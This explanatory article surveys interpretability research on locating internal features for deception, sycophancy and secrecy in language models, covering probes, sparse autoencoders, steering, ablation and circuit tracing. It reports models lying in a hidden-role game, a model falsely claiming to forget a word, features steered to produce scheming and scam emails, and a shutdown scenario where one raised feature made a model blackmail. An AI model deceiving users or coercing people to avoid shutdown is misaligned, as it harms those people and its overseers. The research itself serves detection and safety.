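# Finding internal switches for deception, sycophancy and secrecy in language models, and the misuse of the same knowledge

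## What an internal switch for a behaviour would be

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers choose the training text and the training procedure, which then sets billions of numerical parameters automatically. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those parameters do, and some look for the parts of a model that go with deceiving people, flattering them or keeping things from them. Ideally, they would find a switch, an internal component that people can read to detect a behaviour and change to raise or lower it, with little effect on anything else. A developer could monitor the switch while the model runs or turn it down before release, but someone with worse intentions could turn it up.

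Switches of this kind may not exist. Training rewards a model for its output and doesn't push it to keep deception in one place where an outsider could find it. Whether it does so anyway is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the definition of deception and on what counts as evidence of control.

### Activations and directions

A model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at a particular layer and token are the activations there. A list of, for example, four thousand numbers is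 a vector, a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and most of the work on internal switches is geometry in that space.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated subjects rather than standing for one concept. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds instead to a direction in the space of the network's activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this into two claims: that a combination of concepts is the sum of their directions, and that the strength of a concept is how far the activation extends along its direction. To measure that strength, one takes the dot product of the activation and the direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

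There is good evidence that models store some concepts this way, but Sharkey and colleagues note that at least some models don't store every concept this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes models that appear to lay out the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, though researchers still dispute what underlies the circle. A day of the week may therefore not have its own direction, and deception may not either.

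### More concepts than dimensions

A space of a thousand dimensions can have only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plainly works with more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. They do this when each feature is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

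Shi and colleagues give about the smallest possible case. A network has to store two facts, a and b, in a single number s. Each fact is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the network can set s = a − b. Reading positive values of s as a and negative values as b works whenever at most one fact is present. It fails when both are present, because s is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each fact independently appears in one input in a hundred, both are present in one input in ten thousand. A purely linear reading does far worse. It accounts for at most half of the variation in either fact, however rare they are, so a linear detector's failure to find a fact doesn't prove that the information is missing.

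Real models have more dimensions, so the overlaps can be small. The Welch bound, a classical result, implies that among ten thousand unit-length directions in a thousand dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 0.03, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same line. Small overlaps still add up, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of every overlapping direction that is active. A push along one direction also pushes along the directions that overlap with it.

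### Two ways of finding a direction

To find a direction for deception, a researcher can collect texts in which a model deceives and texts in which it doesn't, record the activation h on each, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where the list of numbers w and the number b are learned, and classes the text as deceptive when the total passes a threshold. A simpler method averages the activations over each set and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to derive directions for refusal, the tendency to decline requests.

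A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no labels at all. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the company Anthropic, the first step computes how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is:

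fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here i numbers the features, eᵢ is the list of weights with which the SAE looks for feature i, and bᵢ is a constant that sets how easily the feature comes on. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a feature can be exactly off. The second step rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) vᵢ

The reconstruction is ĥ, the direction in activation space that belongs to feature i is vᵢ, c is a constant vector, and Σᵢ means a sum over all the features. Training adjusts e, b, v and c to make this loss as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

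L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖vᵢ‖

The bars stand for length. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, with λ setting how heavily, and so pushes the SAE towards using few features at a time. The second term includes the length of vᵢ because the SAE could otherwise shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making every fᵢ tiny and every vᵢ enormous. People name the features only after training, usually from the passages that activate them most strongly.

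A probe tests only for a concept that the researcher chose in advance, and it is only as reliable as the labels used to train it. An SAE can find features that nobody was looking for, but researchers have to guess what each feature represents, and the dictionary may not contain the concept they want. Neither method shows that the model uses the direction for anything. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and Shi and colleagues add that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random, untrained weights.

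The activity penalty also has a side effect called absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, one SAE feature responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", which activates its own feature instead. Shi and colleagues explain that the penalty applies twice if both features are active. If the direction for "short" already includes the S part, the SAE gets the same reconstruction with only one active feature and a smaller penalty. A feature can therefore look precise in every example that activates it and still miss cases that those examples don't reveal.

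### Adding and removing a direction

Once researchers have a direction d, scaled to length one, they can interfere with the model while it runs. To steer it they add a multiple of d to the activation:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove the direction, an operation known as ablation, they subtract exactly as much of d as the activation contains:

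h′ = h − (h · d)d

A three-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let h = (3, 1, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The reading of h along d, or projection, is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Removing the direction means subtracting 2.6d = (1.56, 2.08, 0) from h, which leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose projection on d is zero. Adding 2d to h instead gives (4.2, 2.6, 2) and raises the projection to 4.6.

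The same example shows where side effects come from. Suppose the direction (0, 1, 0) stood for something unrelated, such as French text. Its overlap with d is 0.8, so changing the activation along d also changes the reading for French text. That reading was 1 in the original activation, and it falls to −1.08 after the removal and rises to 2.6 after the addition. A concept along (0, 0, 1), at right angles to d, stays at 2 throughout.

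Another, subtler problem with removal is that zero may not be the neutral value. If ordinary text has a projection of about 2 on d, then an activation with a projection of 0 is as far from ordinary as one with a projection of 4. The later layers may not be able to use the altered activation, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports one model that produced nonsense after this kind of removal.

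Researchers often clamp an SAE feature, which means they hold its activation fᵢ at a chosen value, such as five times the highest value they have seen it take, and run the rest of the computation with that value.

### Deception, sycophancy and secrecy

A landlord who tells a prospective tenant that the boiler works is deceiving her if he knows it is broken and wants to let the flat, but he is only mistaken if he believes what he says. The difference lies in what the speaker believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity" to bring about some outcome. By this definition, a model that invents a book title because it has nothing better to go on is mistaken rather than deceptive.

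Distinguishing a model's lies from its inaccuracies requires a stand-in for belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer a model gives consistently when questions put it under no pressure. A model lies if, when a prompt gives it a reason to mislead, it makes a statement that differs from that belief and that it intends the listener to accept. It is inaccurate if the belief itself is false. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest in their statements (−0.60).

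Deception also varies in sophistication, and Smith and colleagues distinguish its levels using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads birds merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining works, even if its owner wrongly concludes that it needs to urinate. A poker player who bluffs is predicting what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the dog than to the poker player. This matters for the search for switches because a trained reflex and a plan could produce the same false sentence but have little in common inside the model.

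Sycophancy is adapting what one says to please the listener, even when the result is flawed or wrong, which is roughly how *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) summarises the field's usage. For example, a singing teacher might tell a paying pupil that a flat performance was lovely. If the teacher knows it was flat, this is also a small deception. Smith and colleagues nevertheless exclude flattery from what a deception detector should catch, arguing that ordinary behavioural tests can measure it and further training can probably reduce it.

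There may be no single switch for sycophancy, which researchers have since split into separate behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's wrong answer of 5 when it would otherwise have given the right answer, 6. Telling the user "You are fantastic" is sycophantic praise, whatever answer comes with it. Both differ from genuine agreement, where the user says 6 and is right. If a component is active in both genuine and sycophantic agreement, it tracks agreement in general, and turning it down would make the model contradict users who are correct. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise is for the user's work rather than the user, and cites evidence that praise and agreement have separable mechanisms.

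Secrecy is withholding information that one has, and some of it is a duty. A clinic receptionist who openly refuses to tell a caller whether a neighbour is a patient is keeping a secret properly, because the caller has no right to know. A mechanic who scratches a car and leaves the scratch off the repair sheet is concealing something the customer has a right to know, and the concealment works only if nobody notices the omission. An assistant with confidential instructions from the business that runs it can likewise decline to reveal them, or it can lie by denying that it has any.

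Measurements of lying miss a lot of this. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, not omissions, so a model could get a perfect honesty score and still hide a great deal. Detectors may instead flag too much, because legitimate and illegitimate withholding might look much the same inside the model. A secrecy detector would then flag the receptionist too.

### Four tests of a claimed switch

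Four tests, put together from standards that researchers already apply piecemeal, separate a switch from something that merely resembles one:

1. The component is active when the behaviour occurs.
2. Raising it causes the behaviour.
3. Lowering it stops the behaviour.
4. Little else changes.

A feature used as a lie detector can fail by missing lies or by activating when there are none. Templeton and colleagues mainly checked that when a feature is active, its concept is present in the text. For a lie detector, it matters more how reliably the feature activates when the concept is present, which they found harder to measure.

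The second and third tests are easy to confuse. Pushing hard along a direction can make a model lie even if the direction plays no part in the lies the model tells unprompted. Only the third test, removing the direction, checks whether those unprompted lies depend on it.

The fourth test is needed because an edit that reduces a model to gibberish also stops it lying. In a benchmark of 500 concepts that Shi and colleagues review, stronger steering steadily reduced the model's ability to follow instructions under every method tested. They also describe an experiment that gave a strong result on the third test but none on the fourth. Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding harmful intent to the questions cut its score to 48.1%, and turning down one refusal feature brought it back to 93%. The preliminary write-up, from November 2025,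 contains no broad check of what else the change did.

A component that passes one test may well fail another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 SAE features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how closely the words that activate a feature match the words its direction points to in the model's vocabulary. The output score measures whether boosting the feature makes the model more likely to write those words. Features rarely scored high on both. One early-layer feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. When the researchers boosted it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. A later-layer feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it by the right amount made the model write a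 coherent sentence that mentioned hair.

The feature that best detects a behaviour may be useless for controlling it, and vice versa. Arad and colleagues got two to three times better steering by discarding features with low output scores. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the most effective for steering it.

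### Why a feature for lying can stay quiet during a lie

Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it, so a feature named for deception may respond to text about lying rather than to the model's own lying. Novels about adultery, reports of fraud trials and the dictionary entry for "perjury" all contain the idea of deception. A model that gives a customer a false delivery date need not be processing that idea at all, because the reply requires only the order, a date and a polite tone. Similarly, a person telling a practised lie may be thinking about the cover story rather than about lying. In discussing their own deception features, Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

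More fundamentally, a detector can only catch unfamiliar lies if lies have something in common inside the model, and Smith and colleagues see no guarantee that they do. In the easy case, the model has a deception feature that must be active whenever it deceives. For simpler forms of deception, by default they expect a separate mechanism for each habit. As an extreme case, they imagine a model that is just a giant table of stored answers. An outsider could correctly classify some of the answers as deceptive, but no pattern in the table's internal addresses would identify them.

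In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play the hidden leader of one faction in a party game, at the moment when the other players demand to know which side they are on. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. A feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably, but it may have been responding to the subject matter, since the game is about secret roles. When the researchers turned deception-related features down as far as possible in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the model still lied about its side, although the same procedure with a feature for bananas did keep bananas out of the text.

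The study is small, with between 2 and 30 games per model, and is presented as preliminary. A language model wrote the feature labels, so the result is stronger evidence against the labels than against the existence of any direction for deception. It also isn't clear that playing a role in a game involves the same machinery as deceiving a real user. Still, these features failed the first and third tests in a setting where the falsehood was clear, because the prompt had told the model which side it was on.

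A feature that represents the idea of lying can still be useful for detecting deception. Sharkey and colleagues expect it to be hard to tell features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but point out that a crude method that flags both would help to catch the mechanisms. It would also raise a false alarm whenever a conversation turned to fraud or fiction. Suppressing the feature is much less attractive, because the model might get worse at spotting a scam in a user's inbox and still lie as much as before.

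## Searching a model's features without labels

The search for such features in large models began in earnest with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues published their study of it that May and posted it to the preprint server arXiv two years later. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations without labels, then searched the resulting dictionaries for features related to flattery, secrets or betrayal. Claude 3 Sonnet is long obsolete, but researchers still use the method, and several have since tested how reliable the feature names are.

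### Three dictionaries and what they missed

The team recorded activations halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained three SAEs on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A search through the features can't find anything stored in the remaining variance, which was up to 35%.

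The researchers counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, 2% of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features out of 34 million.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got its own feature depended largely on how often it came up in text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary with N working features had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appears once in every N tokens. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of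 magnitude short of a full set, and that completing it by the same method would take more computing power than training the model had.

The missing features could include some that are needed to detect deception. The text used to train the SAEs included none of the human-assistant conversations that Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model. Ordinary web text has many examples of people deceiving one another, but presumably few of AI assistants misleading their users. An SAE trained on it could well have dozens of features for deception between people and none for an assistant misleading its user, the case a monitor most needs to catch. The model might still represent that case by combining several features, which would make it harder to find.

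### Finding one feature among millions

The 34 million features were too many to read through, so Claude models wrote short labels for them and the researchers searched for the ones they wanted. Usually they wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at which features were most active on a particular token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

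The most active features often had to do with punctuation or grammar instead. To filter these out, the researchers used sets of prompts and kept only features that were active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on contrasting ones. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of AIs pretending to be good. They also started from a feature they already knew and looked at its nearest neighbours, the features whose directions were closest to its own. The neighbours of a feature for inner conflict included features for trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt.

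To find features that affected the output, they also used a method called attribution. It takes two possible next words and estimates how much a feature contributes to the model's preference for one over the other:

aᵢ = fᵢ(h) (vᵢ · g)

As before, fᵢ(h) is the activity of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The gradient g gives how fast the gap between the two words' scores changes as each number in the activation changes. If one feature has an activity of 20 and its vᵢ · g is 0.01, its attribution is 0.2. If another has an activity of only 4 but its vᵢ · g is 0.5, its attribution is 2, so the less active feature matters ten times as much to this choice of word.

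When the researchers asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model's answer, Sacramento, depended on features for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. The researchers ablated each active feature in turn to check which ones mattered. Of the ten features whose removal had the largest effect, only three were among the ten most active, while eight were among the ten with the highest attribution. Across this prompt and one other, the effect of removing a feature correlated at about 0.81 with its attribution and only 0.12 with its activity.

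They describe the Bryant prompt as somewhat cherry-picked, and two prompts is a very small sample. Still, the result raises doubts about the rest of the study, which found features mainly by looking for the most active ones.

### Flattery, secrets and treacherous turns

The features included one for sycophantic praise, which responded to lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable" and toasts to the Emperor Nero. A secrecy feature was active on passages about covert operations and anonymous donations. A feature for treacherous turns responded to passages about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market and prosecutors who go back on a deal. Another, for biding time, responded to passages about people who wait years to take revenge.

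An appendix lists ten features under deception and social manipulation, including separate ones for people fooling others, people lying about what they have done, and things that seem benign but are dangerous. How many features a concept has depends partly on the size of the dictionary. San Francisco had one feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A single "deception feature" is therefore probably one of several related features, and turning it down may leave the others unchanged.

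To test what the features did, the researchers clamped them. They fixed the chosen feature at a new value in the SAE's reconstruction and left the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't explain unchanged. To get interesting results, they typically had to set a feature well beyond any value it had reached on ordinary text. They suspected this was because related features normally activate together and they were changing only one. Values around a hundred times the feature's ordinary maximum produced nonsense.

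In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Normally the model answered that the saying was old and explained what it meant. With the praise feature clamped to five times its maximum, the model called the user "an unmatched genius" and accepted the claim. The clamp produced sycophantic agreement as well as praise, but one reply under such strong clamping can't show that the two share a mechanism.

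When the secrecy feature was clamped to five times its maximum, the model used a scratchpad, where it could reason before answering, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. Similarly clamping a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it would ordinarily have refused to do.

In all these demonstrations, the researchers raised a feature. None shows that lowering the praise feature makes a flattering model candid, or that lowering the secrecy feature makes a secretive one open. The study does show the effects of both raising and lowering a feature for errors in computer code. When the researchers raised it, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they lowered it, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the corrected code would have produced.

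### A false promise to forget

In the study's one attempt to correct deception, the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a word and asked the model to forget it. The model claimed that it had, though a language model of this type can't forget a word that is still in the conversation. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising another feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

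Calling the original reply deception goes beyond the evidence. The model may have had no settled view about whether it could forget, or may have taken the instruction as a polite request not to mention the word again. The corrected replies show that it could produce the right information, but not that it meant to mislead.

The researchers also didn't find a component that caused the false claim. They raised two features that pushed the answer towards candour, which is useful if it works reliably, but they didn't remove anything that the false answer depended on. The conflict feature is interesting mainly because nobody had thought to look for it. Its use as a warning sign is limited because it would presumably respond to any dilemma, including an honest discussion of one.

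### What a few examples could do instead

To test whether the SAEs were worth using, Templeton and colleagues also steered with difference-of-averages directions for seven concepts, built from the same few examples they had used to find the features. For gender bias and agreement, these simpler directions worked about as well as the features. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the features changed the output usefully.

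The comparison favours the SAEs in two ways. Steering with the feature had already succeeded for all seven concepts, so the comparison could not reveal a case where only the simpler method worked. One or two examples are also too few for a reliable average, and the researchers acknowledge that the simpler methods might do as well or better with more data.

The researchers were also cautious about the safety features. They thought the work showed that many features could plausibly be useful for safety, but not that any were. They weren't surprised to find such features in a model trained on many stories of betrayal and flattery, and were more interested in when the features activate. When they asked the model about itself, the features that responded most strongly included one for people saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. One of the questions was "How are you doing?", which a person might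 well answer with "I'm fine", and the researchers warned against inferring anything about the model's inner life from such labels.

One hopeful sign was that a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. If deception features worked the same way, an SAE trained on stories about lying might also detect when a model is lying.

### Trying the labels on strategic lies

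DeLeeuw and colleagues tested that hope on other models with a party game, and found, discouragingly, that most features labelled as deception stayed inactive while a Gemma model lied. They adapted the game from Secret Hitler and scripted the first five rounds, so the model only had to speak in the sixth. The rules forbade lying, but the winner of the game's election could pardon it. The researchers prompted the model to play ruthlessly to win, so its lies were close to what they had asked for.

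The models still lied in versions without political content. In one, the factions were snails and slugs, and Llama 3.3 70B, playing the leader of the slugs, insisted "I am a Snail". The researchers tried adjusting more than a hundred deception-related features, but neither the lowest nor the highest setting stopped such lies, even for a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Adjusting features related to the model's identity often sent it into repetitive loops.

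The same tool had worked on bananas, but they are a much easier target because a topic has its own vocabulary, which disappears when the topic is removed. Lies have no distinctive words. A snail telling the truth and a slug lying would both say "I am a Snail", so an intervention to stop the lie has to change how the model uses information about its role.

The study got a more positive result when it ignored the labels. The researchers gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or did neither. When they plotted the SAE activations, the responses in which the model traded formed separate clusters from the refusals. The paper presents this as evidence that unlabelled features can separate deceptive responses from compliant ones, but the researchers sorted the responses by trading and had no category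 for concealment. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". The clusters could simply reflect the difference in subject matter between making a trade and declining to. In a more direct test, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained detectors on labelled lies and found no clear gain from SAE features over ordinary activations in Gemma-2-27B.

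### Deception or secrecy? The hidden key

Researchers can also choose features by what they do. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) did this in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one part of a layer from that part's input. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later ones.

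Each of their 100 prompts gave the model a secret key, a string such as "xhf2l1jk", and an instruction to keep it hidden, private or confidential. A user then asked for the key. The researchers started from words such as "hidden" in the instruction, followed the connections towards the output, and picked out features that seemed to concern concealment or negation. They kept a feature if changing it made the model disclose a key it had been withholding, or withhold one it had been disclosing. The published list has 112 deception features, but a few are repeated, so only 108 are different.

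Lowering the ten features that occurred most often together made the model disclose the key in every case where it had been withholding it. Raising them was much less reliable. It made the model withhold the key in 21% of the cases where it had been disclosing it, but also made it disclose the key in half of the cases where it had been withholding it, which suggests that these features don't simply control concealment.

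One possible explanation is the strength of the intervention. The researchers added or subtracted five times a feature's current activity x, so raising it gave x + 5x = 6x and lowering it gave x − 5x = −4x. Lowering a feature therefore strongly reversed it, which is a harsher change than switching it off. Changes that large may disrupt the model's ability to follow the instruction, whether the features are raised or lowered. The comparison groups don't rule this out, because the researchers drew them from the same list of deception features. Lowering two of the ten features together, those labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", made the model disclose the key every time, while lowering pairs drawn from the other eight did so in 45.8% of cases on average. There was no comparison group of unrelated features to show how often a change of this size would have the same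 effect by accident.

A larger problem is that the experiment measures secrecy rather than deception. Lim and colleagues define deception as intentionally withholding information because of an explicit instruction, and they classed every reply that didn't contain the key as deceptive. That class would include the lie "There is no key", but also a garbled answer or "I can't share that", which is an honest refusal that leaves the user with no false belief. The secrecy was also legitimate, since the model was obeying its instructions. About half of the labels on the list contain "secret" or "secrecy", and only two mention deception.

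It may not even measure the decision to keep a secret. Many of the features are in the early layers and have one-word labels such as "secret", "hidden" and "private", which are close to the words of the instruction. If lowering them stops the model from recognising that the key is meant to be hidden, it will disclose the key as it would have without the instruction. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar problem with features chosen for being more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these features, depending on the model, layer and data, so they may be tracking the vocabulary of reasoning. Lim and colleagues could test for this by rewording the instruction without the usual words for secrecy, and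 could separate secrecy from deception by comparing refusals with denials.

### When a label doesn't name the effect

Even a feature that changes behaviour may not do what its label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked at a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model wrote sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The natural label is "AI self-disclaimer", which suggests that raising the feature will produce more disclaimers. They added different amounts of the feature's direction to the model's activations while asking it questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient. For scale, those activations had an average length of about 1,577.

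| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Both raising and lowering the feature made disclaimers rarer. At +500 the model often replaced them with musings on being "deep in contemplation and introspection", so raising the feature to make the model more modest about its inner life would have had the opposite effect.

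Much of the text at +500 was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 replies passed the researchers' checks for intact prose. But when they lowered a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B, nearly nine in ten replies passed the same checks. The share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Such switches don't seem to be common, since a screen of 50 features in the Qwen model found no other coherent case.

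The same study makes it harder to interpret the failure to stop lies in the party game. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen lowered three features of the Qwen model related to introspection, one at a time, by 500, and the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they lowered all three at once, some recipes kept their layout but had placeholders such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+" in place of real content. About one in ten replies across six prompts had such placeholders, compared with 6 in 2,400 when they made equally large changes in random directions. Apparently the features could compensate for one another. If deception features can too, seeing no change after lowering one is weak evidence that it plays no role in deception, and lowering the whole group may damage unrelated abilities.

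The damage can also be hard to detect. Automatic checks for repeated words or very short replies missed some text in which the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A steering experiment that relies on those checks can appear to have few side effects when it has many.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a related gap in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The model had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some SAE features responded strongly to one particular name, but removing fifteen of them at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Among those fifteen, the more selective a feature was for its name, the less it tended to affect the answer (a correlation of −0.56). Fifteen features in one old model can't establish a general rule, but they show that a feature's selectivity can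 be a misleading guide to its effect.

### Predicting which feature will work

If two features respond to the same text but only one affects behaviour, they should differ in what they connect to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from May, describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and to similar passages. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second fed into later features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

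The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and 1 means it always ranked it last, so random guessing would average 0.5. When the model saw only the passages that most activated each feature, which are the usual basis for a label, it scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes lowered the score to 0.446. Also adding the later features that each one connects to lowered it to 0.355.

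The numbers of features are small and the improvement is modest. The first figure is striking because a strong model, given the evidence researchers normally use to name a feature, barely beat chance at choosing which of several similar features would change the output.

Anthropic also tried the method on dangerous behaviour. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail the person. Several features related to desperation had similar activating text. Most connected to later features for discussing desperation, but one connected to features for acting on it. Of these features, only that one made the model blackmail the person when raised.

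The distinction between knowing about lies and telling them also applies to desperation, and here it was visible in the feature's connections but not in the text that activates the feature. The researchers tested only one scenario and artificially increased the feature's activation. The model refuses without that increase, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same feature would contribute if a model chose blackmail unprompted, or whether lowering it would stop such a model.

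## Tracing the circuit behind a false or withheld answer

In the desperation experiment, only one of several similar features led to blackmail, and it differed from the others in its connections. Circuit tracing maps such connections for a single answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer while features for harm, refusal and the right answer are all active. Knowing which features are active isn't enough to tell whether the model misjudged the facts, withheld the answer or erred for an unrelated reason. Each explanation implies a different route through the model, so tracing which components feed into which can help tell them apart.

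*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a simple case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So the Texas features were a causal step in producing the answer.

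### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of such a route, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part processes the information at each token separately. The neurons in the feed-forward part are hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute made of features, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like the transcoder in the hidden-key experiment, it predicts the feed-forward output from the input, but each of its features can contribute to its own layer and every later one:

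a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to l

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) lists the activity of that layer's features, and E and D are tables of learned weights. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training brings the estimate ŷ(l) as close as possible to the real feed-forward output while keeping most features off.

Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers produces a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

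The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, they add the difference back as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which record how much information moves from each token to each other token, and hold them fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may use a different mechanism.

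With attention fixed, the strength of the connection from a source s to a target t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activity, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. Suppose a Texas feature has an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.6 on a feature for saying "Austin". It contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 to that feature's input. If a feature for capitals contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 4.5, and the Texas feature accounts for two-thirds of it.

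A full graph can have millions of connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output, typically removing about nine-tenths of all nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand and suppress these groups in the original model to check that the effects match the graph.

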